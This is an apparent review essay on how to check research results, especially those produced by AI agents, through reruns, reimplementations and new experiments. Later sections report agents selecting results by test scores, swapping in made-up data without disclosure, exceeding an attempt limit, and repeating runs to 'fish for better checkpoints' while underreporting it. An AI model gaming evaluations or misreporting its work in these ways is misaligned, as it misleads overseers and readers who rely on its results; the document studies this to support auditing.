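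In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models on MMLU under five rules for extracting answers. With a strict rule that accepted only phrases such as "answer is X", the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 came first, ahead of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. With a looser rule that also accepted "X is the answer", the 14-billion version came first. An agent that compared these models without describing its extraction rule could honestly report either ranking. Jo and colleagues suspect that undisclosed rules explain some of the gaps between published and reproduced scores.

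The largest audit of this kind, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. For each benchmark, the researchers reconstructed both the documented procedure and the one in the released code, and noted where the two differed or left something open. One benchmark's code stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break before any answer, so its replies were empty. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before looking for the answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

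Most choices have far smaller effects. In the same audit, changing the extraction rule moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect among the affected models was 1.3 points. Other benchmarks also look fairly stable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that better answer extraction for Korean questions barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.99). In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, changing the prompt's wording typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models in the middle of the ranking changed places because their scores were so close.

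Whether a choice is harmless therefore depends on the size of the claimed difference. A shift of 1.3 points hardly matters when one model leads another by 20, but it is larger than the gain in the regulariser paper.

### Many analysts with the same data

Many more programs are admissible when analysts receive only a question and a dataset, and no description of a method. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which means slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found similar disagreement in 2020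 among teams that analysed one brain-imaging dataset.

Many of these differences may come from steps that papers describe briefly or not at all. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) cites a many-analyst study by Huntington-Klein and colleagues as evidence that many of them come from how analysts prepare and clean the data.

Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI analysts. They ran four language models 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football data, and told each analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on a question about television news and political views they differed even in the direction of the effect. Depending on the dataset, analysts told to find support for the hypothesis did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts given a sceptical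 prompt.

A reimplementer gets a method as well as a question, which should greatly narrow the range of possible analyses. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving AI analysts the documented method of one of the 29 research teams that had analyzed the football data, and letting them deviate where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, and the choices the team had not documented did not change the conclusion. The test covered only one method on one dataset, but it suggests that an ordinary description can sometimes be enough to reproduce a conclusion.

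Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded how agents select among analyses. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On the question of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, some agents were given a prompt expressing a pro-immigration belief and others a prompt expressing the opposite belief. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents explored different models, and the final choice of what to report widened the gap.

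The gap remained, though smaller, when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real relation to attitudes. This is like the regulariser example, but with a true effect of zero. Across four research questions, 137 of 160 analyses also passed an AI review of their methods, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. A rerun would presumably have confirmed nearly all of the analyses, since these agents had no need to invent numbers.

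Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is within the set. They call it the m-value:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the admissible ones. An m-value is based on how results vary across analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on how they would vary across new datasets under the same analysis. The researchers estimated the distribution of T for the immigration question from 4,392 agent analyses that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. One human analysis found a very strong negative effect (z = −12.2), but its m-value was only 0.03.

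Of the results that human teams had reported on this question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' distribution. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that humans use a wider range of methods than agents do, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent used.

The m-value is also fairly insensitive to modest searches. A gain 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, like that of the best of the eight regulariser programs, has an m-value of about 0.15. Nobody would find that suspicious, even though selection produced more than half of the reported gain.

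### Which choices a paper has to state

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined the code of 223 analyses of the football data, 204 of them by AI analysts, and found about 18 analytic decisions in each. A language model given only the reports could recover about 64% of the AI analysts' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. Only 7% to 9% of decisions were completely missing from the reports, though this figure roughly doubled when a different model read them. Many of the other unrecovered decisions were probably described too vaguely to reconstruct.

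But most of these decisions make little difference. Balaji and colleagues identified 317 questions on which the analyses could differ, and only 17 were both common and seriously contested. The method for estimating standard errors had the strongest association with an analysis's conclusion about referee bias, almost three times as strong as the next question's. These are only associations, because nobody assigned the choices at random, and analysts who make one unusual choice may well make others.

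A checker who has the supplied code can do better by running an experiment. The checker first lists the choices that the description leaves open, including any assumptions that reimplementers noted in their comments, and any steps in the code that the paper doesn't mention. The party codes and the F-statistic in Kohler and colleagues' study would both be on such a list. For each item, the checker picks an alternative that another competent implementer might have used, changes only that part of the code and runs both conditions again. The checker should settle the list and the tolerance before seeing any results, to avoid selecting among variants as the agent may have done.

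Suppose the agent's script dropped the 300 blurriest test images in both conditions. The results for the regulariser paper might then look like this:

| Change to the supplied code | Without regulariser | With regulariser | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 91.4% | 92.6% | 1.2 |
| scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 | 91.6% | 92.7% | 1.1 |
| keep the 300 blurriest test images | 90.4% | 91.6% | 1.2 |
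| compute R before the nonlinear function instead of after | 91.4% | 91.7% | 0.3 |

The tolerance for the gain was about 0.53 points with five seeds per condition. Pixel scaling keeps the gain within this tolerance. Keeping the blurry images lowers both accuracies by a point but does not change the gain, so the claim about the regulariser still holds. The paper should still mention removing those images, because some readers will compare accuracies. The definition of R changes the conclusion, so a paper that omits it has not properly described its method.

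Some of these tests need almost no computation. Berriche and colleagues reuse saved model outputs when a choice affects only the scoring, and generate new outputs only for choices that affect an earlier step. Choices that affect training need more computation, since each alternative for the regulariser paper takes ten training runs. The checker may also have to tune the settings again, because settings tuned for the original code can make any alternative look worse than it is. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, searched for the best learning rate for every variant of PPO they tested.

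Changing one choice at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. In the immigration data, Miao and colleagues found no single choice that separated positive from negative results, but a model given all the choices together predicted the sign of the result with an AUROC of 0.92.

The method can also fail when the effects add up. Suppose the choice made on each of the three open questions in the eight-program example independently adds or subtracts a small amount from the gain. If the agent reported the best program, switching any one choice would lower the gain by about 0.46 points on average, which is within the tolerance of 0.53, so each choice could pass as harmless. Switching all three would lower the gain by about 1.4 points and eliminate it. A checker should therefore be suspicious when every change lowers the gain, even if each drop is small.

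Testing every combination avoids this problem but quickly takes too many runs. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four techniques, but ten two-way choices would give 1,024. A checker could instead run perhaps 20 randomly chosen combinations and see where the reported gain falls among them. This samples the set of admissible programs without anyone writing new code. A reimplementation can still reveal the effect of a choice that nobody listed, which this sampling can't.

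When a whole field faces the same choice, a shared tool can save authors from explaining it in every paper. Post released SacreBLEU, which splits the reference translations into words in a fixed way and prints a short line of settings for authors to copy into their papers. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

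## What agreement and disagreement between the checks show

A reported number can match the rerun, the reimplementation, both or neither. Each combination leaves different explanations open:

| Rerun | Reimplementation | Explanations that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| matches | matches | the result is right for the setting tested; the text and code share a flaw; the author and the checker made the same mistake; the tolerance was too wide |
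| matches | does not match | the code departs from the text; the code has hidden preprocessing; an unstated choice affects the result; the new code has a bug |
| does not match | matches | the agent handed over a different version of the code; the rerun's software changed the result; the checker had seen the number and worked towards it |
| does not match | does not match | the number is invented or comes from the wrong source; the original run was lucky; several faults occur together |

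Papers often pass a rerun but fail a reimplementation. Kohler and colleagues had agents reimplement the methods of 48 papers that had all passed a rerun, and even the strongest agents reproduced only a little over 40% of the coefficients almost exactly.

A reimplementation can match the reported result when the supplied code does not. This can happen when an agent fills in its results table, revises the method and then hands over the latest code. If the paper still describes the older version, new code written from that description will give the reported number.

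When neither check reproduces the paper's result, the checker should compare the two checks' results. Suppose the regulariser paper reports a gain of 1.2 points, but the rerun and the new code both give 0.4. The supplied code and the description then seem to agree, and the error is most likely in the reported number. If the rerun gives 0.4 and the new code gives −0.3, at least two things are probably wrong, and one of them may be the new code.

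Desai and colleagues suggest that when validation studies conflict, the more demanding one should generally take precedence. They rank a reimplementation above a rerun that doesn't examine whether the experiment is correct. This is a sensible default for someone who has to decide today whether to rely on a paper, but a bug in the new code could lead them to reject a sound result. It's better to find out why the two programs differ.

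### Finding where two programs differ

The checker can swap parts between the two programs. Suppose the agent's code gives a gain of 1.2 points and the new code gives 0.1. The checker moves the agent's function for R into the new code and retrains the networks. If the gain rises to 1.2, the difference probably lies in that function, and putting the new function into the agent's code should lower the gain to 0.1. If only one swap has the expected effect, the function matters only in combination with something else.

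With 16 parts to compare, the checker can swap eight at once, then four from whichever half caused the disagreement, and so on. This finds the cause in four swaps, but only if a single part is responsible, and each swap requires new training runs.

Comparing intermediate values takes less computation because it requires no training. The checker loads the same saved network into both programs, feeds both the same 100 images, and prints the scaled pixels, the activations in each layer, R and the total loss. If the pixels and activations agree but R does not, the programs calculate R differently. This method can't reveal differences in steps the checker doesn't compare, and random steps are easy to leave out because their values differ between runs anyway.

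Once the checker has found the step, the paper's description of it usually shows what is at fault. If the text is clear and the new code departs from it, the checker made a mistake and should fix the code and rerun it. If the supplied code departs from a clear text, the reported result comes from a method the paper doesn't describe. If the text allows both versions, neither program is wrong, but the paper has left out a choice that affects its result. Kohler and colleagues had a language model make similar judgments.

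### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

*Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009, while growth at lower levels of debt averaged about 3% to 4%. Supporters of spending cuts cited the paper widely. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth cited in a 2013 budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed.

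Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to recompute the averages in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. They failed because the files did not show which series, years and methods the paper had used. On its own, this was weak evidence against the paper. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, whose results came very close to the published numbers. Herndon and colleagues posted their critique eleven days later.

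They objected to three steps in the spreadsheet. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped five countries. The calculation also left out several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and the paper did not mention this. Finally, the spreadsheet averaged each country's years and then gave every country equal weight. After those omissions, New Zealand's only year with debt above 90% was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

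Herndon and colleagues then calculated growth at high debt with every combination of the three steps, which amounts to a complete exchange of components:

| Steps kept from the original spreadsheet | Average growth with debt above 90% |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2.2% |
| row error | 1.9% |
| omitted years | 1.9% |
| equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| row error and omitted years | 1.7% |
| row error and equal weights | 1.4% |
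| omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| all three | 0.0% |
| all three, plus a number copied wrongly | −0.1% |

Each step on its own lowers the average by only 0.3 points, so a checker who added them separately to the corrected calculation would explain 0.9 of the 2.2 points that they remove together. In the original spreadsheet, by contrast, correcting the row error alone raises the average by 0.3 points, restoring the omitted years alone raises it by 1.4, and changing the weights alone raises it by 1.7. The omitted years and the equal weights lower the average much more in combination, because the omission removes New Zealand's good years and the equal weights make its bad year count for a seventh of the result. It therefore helps to test each change from both the corrected calculation and the original spreadsheet.

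Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the row error but disputed the other two criticisms, according to CNNMoney's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique*. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) accused the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, because a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next. The spreadsheet showed what Reinhart and Rogoff had calculated but could not resolve how to weight the countries.

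### Seven years of disagreement about cold water

Pure water can stay liquid far below its usual freezing point, and some physicists think it then has two liquid forms with different densities. Groups at Princeton and Berkeley looked for these forms in simulations of the same computer model of water, called ST2, so their results should have agreed. Each group calculated how the liquid's free energy varies with density. A graph of this has one low point, or basin, for each form the liquid can take. The Princeton group found two basins, while David Limmer and David Chandler at Berkeley found one, according to Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018).

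The groups compared intermediate values early on. Limmer and Chandler (2013), in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models*, report that the groups exchanged arrangements of 200 molecules and calculated the same energies and the same measure of crystal order. Average density and compressibility also agreed, within statistical error, at two combinations of temperature and pressure. Limmer and Chandler concluded that an implementation error did not seem to be the cause of the disagreement. They thought the Princeton simulations were too short and the second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. The Princeton group ran longer simulations, repeated the calculation with half a dozen methods and still found two liquids.

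The Princeton group asked for the Berkeley code in late 2013 and got a working version in 2016, after Chandler had written in *Nature* that the scripts were freely available on request. Jeremy Palmer, who led the search for the bug, took about a week to identify three or four suspicious places. Testing them took the team a few months.

The error was in how the program generated new arrangements of the molecules. It gave them starting velocities and let them move for a short time. Limmer and Chandler had written that the velocities followed the Boltzmann distribution, the normal spread of velocities at a given temperature. But the code picked pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms. As a result, the molecules behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than intended, too hot for two separate liquids to exist.

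When Palmer's team replaced this step with a standard one, the discrepancy disappeared. According to the abstract of a 2018 talk, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models*, they also reran the original code. Uncorrected, it reproduced the single basin that Limmer and Chandler had published. The corrected code gave two basins, and its results for how the liquid's density depends on temperature and pressure closely matched those of two independent programs. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published their findings in *Comment on “The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition”* (2018), in the same journal as the Berkeley papers. Limmer still maintains that the technique was unconventional but not necessarily wrong.

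The early comparison missed the fault because it mostly tested steps other than the faulty one. The exchanged arrangements were snapshots, which can show whether two programs calculate energy in the same way but not whether they move the molecules correctly. The agreement in average densities is harder to explain, since Palmer's team later found that the fault distorted them. Two test points may have been too few, or the comparison may have been too imprecise.

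Rerunning the Berkeley group's code in 2011 would have matched the published results and seemed to vindicate the group. Someone who reimplemented the method from the paper's text would have drawn the velocities from the Boltzmann distribution and probably found two liquids. Like the Princeton group, they would have had a different answer and no way to explain the difference without the code.

### Eleven algorithms and a coding agent

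Coding agents can now do much of this investigation. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code eleven papers from fields such as bioinformatics, network security and molecular simulation. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce a result, using the authors' code or data where available, and then write a better implementation.

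Suwannik reports that some of the authors' code departed from the written description, and that some of the agent's first reimplementations did not reproduce the published results. The agent found errors in its formulas by comparing its output with the papers' tables, and it resolved conflicts between text and code by reading the code. For a pattern-mining paper, the code on GitHub produced a different number of patterns from the published number. Suwannik suspects that the repository does not hold the exact version used for the paper. Such a mismatch can make a rerun fail even when a reimplementation succeeds.

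The study doesn't show how common such conflicts are, because Suwannik did not count them. He also accepted the agent's results without running the code outside Claude Code, although the agent had sometimes picked the wrong data files or used a synthetic dataset without flagging a problem.

In the study's graph-learning experiment, an agent that could see the published numbers had not beaten the published result after 20 attempts, the limit in its instructions, and it continued to 38. An agent reimplementing a method could be just as persistent in revising its code until the results match, and that match would mean very little.

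### How much a mismatch proves

Locating a difference takes time and requires the supplied code. Before doing that work, or when the code is missing, a checker may want to know how likely it is that the paper is at fault. Bayes' rule gives an answer if the checker can estimate three quantities. The values here are illustrative, not measured:

- 30% of papers of this kind have a fault that a reimplementation could expose.
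- A reimplementation fails to match in 80% of the papers with such a fault.
- It also fails to match in 30% of the papers without one, because of the checker's own errors.

Of 100 papers, 30 would then have a fault, and 24 of those would produce a mismatch. So would 21 of the 70 sound papers. The probability that a mismatch means a fault in the paper is therefore

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

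A single mismatch is only slightly more likely to come from the paper than from the checker. If a second implementer works independently and also fails to match, the probability becomes

0.3 × 0.8² / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.192 / 0.255 ≈ 0.75

If the second implementer matches instead, the probability falls to about 0.25, a little below where it started.

These results depend heavily on how often the checker makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a 20-function reimplementation, even a good agent made a mistake 64% of the time. If every such mistake caused a mismatch, one mismatch would raise the probability of a fault only from 0.30 to 0.35. Even careful programmers can produce different numbers. Raff and Farris cite work from the 1990s by Hatton, who found that independent implementations of the same algorithm, with the same inputs and parameters, agreed to only one significant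 figure.

Matches are more informative with the original values. A faulty paper produces a match 20% of the time and a sound one 70% of the time, so one match lowers the probability of a fault from 0.30 to 0.11. This assumes the checker is no more likely than anyone else to repeat the author's mistakes.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using whichever output most versions produced. This works very well if the versions fail independently, because two of them would then rarely fail on the same input.

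Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

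Six of Knight and Leveson's programs never failed, and 23 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. But there were 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because their test statistic was 100.51, above the threshold of 2.33.

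About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the values. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two angles that mean a straight line. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since a preliminary analysis found every one of them at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, reimplementations that run without obvious problems could have more faults in common than early drafts do.

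Knight and Leveson studied one small program and were careful not to generalise from it. They concluded that multiple versions are less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently, but not that they are useless.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. Two or more of these failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

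Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. So correlated errors reduce the value of a second or third implementation but don't remove it.

Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Models agreed substantially, and they agreed more when they were more accurate or had characteristics in common. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A checker who switches to a better model will probably see fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be more similar to those of other good models.

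*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is a good reason not to take a vote among reimplementations when checking a paper. If four programs find no gain from a paper's regulariser and a fifth finds a gain of 1.2 points, the checker should look for the step where the fifth differs, because the fifth may be the only correct program.

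These percentages don't apply directly to reimplementations. A multiple-choice question has few wrong options, so two models will sometimes pick the same one by chance. But a faulty experiment can produce almost any number, so if two reimplementations both report a gain of 0.37 points, they are probably either both right or both wrong for the same reason.

### Checkers that remember the code

A reimplementation is not independent of the original code if the model writing it saw that code during training, even if the checker hides the repository. For example, a model asked to implement word2vec from its paper may well write the released version from memory. That reimplementation would match the published results and hide the conflict between the paper and the released code.

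The script behind a new agent-written paper can't be in the checker's training data, but the agent may have built it on a popular public repository that the checker was also trained on. If that repository rescales images in an unusual way, the script and the checker's reimplementation may both do so, even if neither description mentions it.

Choosing recent papers helps only if they are newer than the model's training data. Suwannik limited his search to papers published after 2021, partly so that improvements to them would be less likely to appear in that data. That cutoff offers little protection with models released in 2026.

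A checker can test whether the model is relying on memory by changing a detail in the description, such as saying that R uses the second hidden layer when the original used the last. If the new code still penalises the last layer, the model is not working from the text.

### What a shared mistake does to the calculation

A common-cause error is a mistake that two parties both make because they share a model, training data or a source. Its effect on the calculation depends on which parties share it.

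If two checkers share their mistakes, a second mismatch adds less. Suppose the second checker's outcome simply repeats the first's in a fraction c of cases and is independent in the rest. If one checker fails to match with probability p, the probability that both do is

p × (c + (1 − c) × p)

With c = 0.5, the probability of two mismatches is 0.72 for papers with a fault (p = 0.8) and 0.195 for sound papers (p = 0.3). Two mismatches then give a probability of 0.61 that the paper is at fault, compared with 0.75 when c = 0. If c = 1, running more copies of the checker leaves the probability at 0.53.

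If the author and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, a match is weaker evidence that the paper is sound. Suppose that when a paper has a fault, the checker repeats it half the time and so matches the reported number. In the other half of cases, the checker still matches 20% of the time. The probability of a match for a faulty paper is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, close to the 0.7 for a sound paper.

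| Outcome | Probability of a fault, independent checkers | Probability of a fault, half of the mistakes shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one mismatch, then another | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| one match | 0.11 | 0.27 |

The prior probability was 0.30, so a match from such a checker provides almost no evidence. The assumption that half of the mistakes are shared is illustrative, because none of the studies above measured this for reimplementations of papers. But agents can now produce many reimplementations, and readers could easily mistake ten matches from the author's own model for ten independent pieces of evidence.

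### Choosing a second implementer

Using a different model is more useful than changing the prompt or programming language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Voting among groups of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the benefit expected if the programs had failed independently, while groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. With five programs, voting raised the share of correct solutions from 88% to 91%.

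Their problems came from programming contests and had precise specifications. A paper's description leaves more details unspecified, and copies of one model will probably fill those gaps in similar ways. Using the same model for a second opinion on a paper could therefore be an even worse choice than these figures suggest.

Ron and colleagues' experiment shows that switching to a new programming language does little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code found 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Across all 48 programs, only 429 inputs caused two or more to fail, so at least 416 inputs must have caused two or more failures in each language. A different language can still expose a fault in a software library, such as a statistical function with an unusual default.

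A human implementer is less likely than a model to remember the original code, unless they work in the same field. People also don't share a model's training, but they learn from similar textbooks and can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did. One person and one model are probably a better pair than two people or two models, but the two experiments with the missile program didn't test mixed groups.

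The implementers also need separate descriptions. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same specification, thought that none of the shared faults they described came from it. Either way, an error in a shared description will affect everyone who uses it. Suppose a model extracts the method from the regulariser paper and writes "first hidden layer" instead of "last". Five implementers using five different models could then all get the same low gain, and their agreement would look like strong evidence against a sound paper. This would be much less likely if another model or a person prepared the second implementer's description.

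## Testing the claim with a different experiment

Even implementers who work from separate descriptions and make no mistakes will confirm a wrong result if the method is flawed. Suppose the image collection behind the regulariser paper contains several photographs of each object, and the agent's code splits the photographs at random into training and test sets, as the paper describes. Many test images then show an object that also appears in the training set, so 92.6% is a poor measure of how well the network would recognise new objects. A rerun and a careful reimplementation both give 92.6%, because both split the photographs in the same way.

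The ReAgent audit found some form of leakage in seven of its 96 repositories. Agents that search for a high score may also arrive at a flawed method without looking for one. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of agents' solutions to AI research tasks. Only three counted as novel after manual review, and agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to produce a validated new approach. If an agent's paper describes such a loophole as part of the method, the text and code agree, so rerunning the code and reimplementing the method both succeed.

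### What a new experiment can change

A conceptual replication can expose a shared flaw because it doesn't have to repeat the flawed step. The checker can change the data, the measure, the model or the design of the comparison:

| What changes | Example for the regulariser paper | Flaw it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | score the networks on photographs of different objects | the same objects in the training and test sets; λ chosen on the test images |
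| Measure | average the accuracy over classes, so that rare classes count equally | a gain that comes only from the commonest class |
| Model | train a larger network | a gain that depends on one architecture |
| Design | tune the baseline as carefully as the regularised network | an unfair comparison |

If the regulariser still helps after all four changes, none of these flaws can fully explain the original gain, so the result supports the claim that the regulariser raises accuracy. A matching rerun is evidence only that this code produces 92.6% on these images.

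The new experiment has to change the flawed step, though. A checker who switches to a text classifier but still picks λ by test accuracy will probably find a gain there too, because of the same flaw.

Changing the data alone can make a large difference. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved some starting code while tuning it on one year's data. On a later year's data, the gains shrank by two thirds. Rerunning the improved code on the original year's data would not have revealed this.

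### Four pitfalls in two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, make four methodological mistakes: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. The researchers invented a task to prevent the systems from relying on memorised results. In it, a classifier has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

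To test benchmark choice, the researchers gave each system a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under random names, and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five levels 47.1% of the time when the list included the best previous score on each dataset, and 18.0% of the time when it didn't. Random choice would give 20%. The scores were higher for easier datasets, so the system seems to have favoured datasets where high accuracy looked achievable. A paper can name its four datasets accurately and still give a misleading picture of the method, and rerunning the code on the same four would not correct it.

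To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A classifier that hadn't trained on those labels should then score at most about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on them. They found no cases of this, but The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, scoring 100% in three. In those five runs, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. The systems' papers did not always disclose the replacement, and where they didn't, comparing the paper with the code could have caught it without a new experiment.

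Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and added label errors that lowered one more than the other. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even in the ten where it gave the lower score. This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to make the result look better. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both measures but sometimes substituted one of its own.

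The clearest problem was that both systems used test scores to choose between experiments. Each system generates several candidate experiments and uses a language model to pick the best. The researchers collected sets of five candidates in which the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They reversed the test scores within each set and left everything else unchanged. The AI Scientist-v2 had never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, but after the reversal it picked that candidate 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

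A system that selects in this way will tend to report methods that happen to suit the test set, like the agent in the earlier example that reported the best of eight programs. The selected method's code runs correctly, and the paper may describe it correctly. A new test set removes the advantage because the agent could not have selected for it.

### What logs add for an auditor

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could spot these problems without running a new experiment. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the problem, so guessing would be right half the time. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

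| Pitfall | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance overall. The logs are especially important for detecting post-hoc selection because they contain the discarded experiments that the paper leaves out.

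The improved figures are still not good enough for screening papers. The auditor caught 78.3% of the problems but also flagged 30% of the projects without one. If ten papers in a hundred had a given problem, it would flag about eight of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound papers. The rates for leakage and metric misuse are also uncertain because the researchers had to insert many of the examples by hand, and inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

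An auditor also has to recognise the flaw, whereas a new test set can lower an inflated score even if nobody knows why it was inflated.

### Reporting the luckiest run

Recent agents have also knowingly selected favourable results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built InnovationEval to test whether agents can invent a technique for post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time. When their ideas did not improve scores much, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually make the method look better.

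The transcripts show that both Fable 5 and Sol recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics, while Sol's write-up did not mention repeats at all. Owen and Bye concluded that Fable 5's technique had brought no improvement.

Training again with fresh seeds would probably expose this, but scoring the saved checkpoint again would not. In the regulariser example, accuracies varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.255 points, so the best of 20 runs that differ only in seed would beat the average by nearly half a point.

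New test data can help even if retraining takes too much compute. A lucky checkpoint may have slightly better weights, or it may happen to get more of the original test questions right. The second advantage disappears with new questions. The checker still has to train several networks to measure the method rather than one checkpoint.

### Reproducible papers that reviewers rejected

An agent can also work honestly and still produce a paper that doesn't support its claim. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote them to review the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing resources for experiments.

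The agents ran hundreds of experiments and provided code for every result, including a single script to reproduce them all. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

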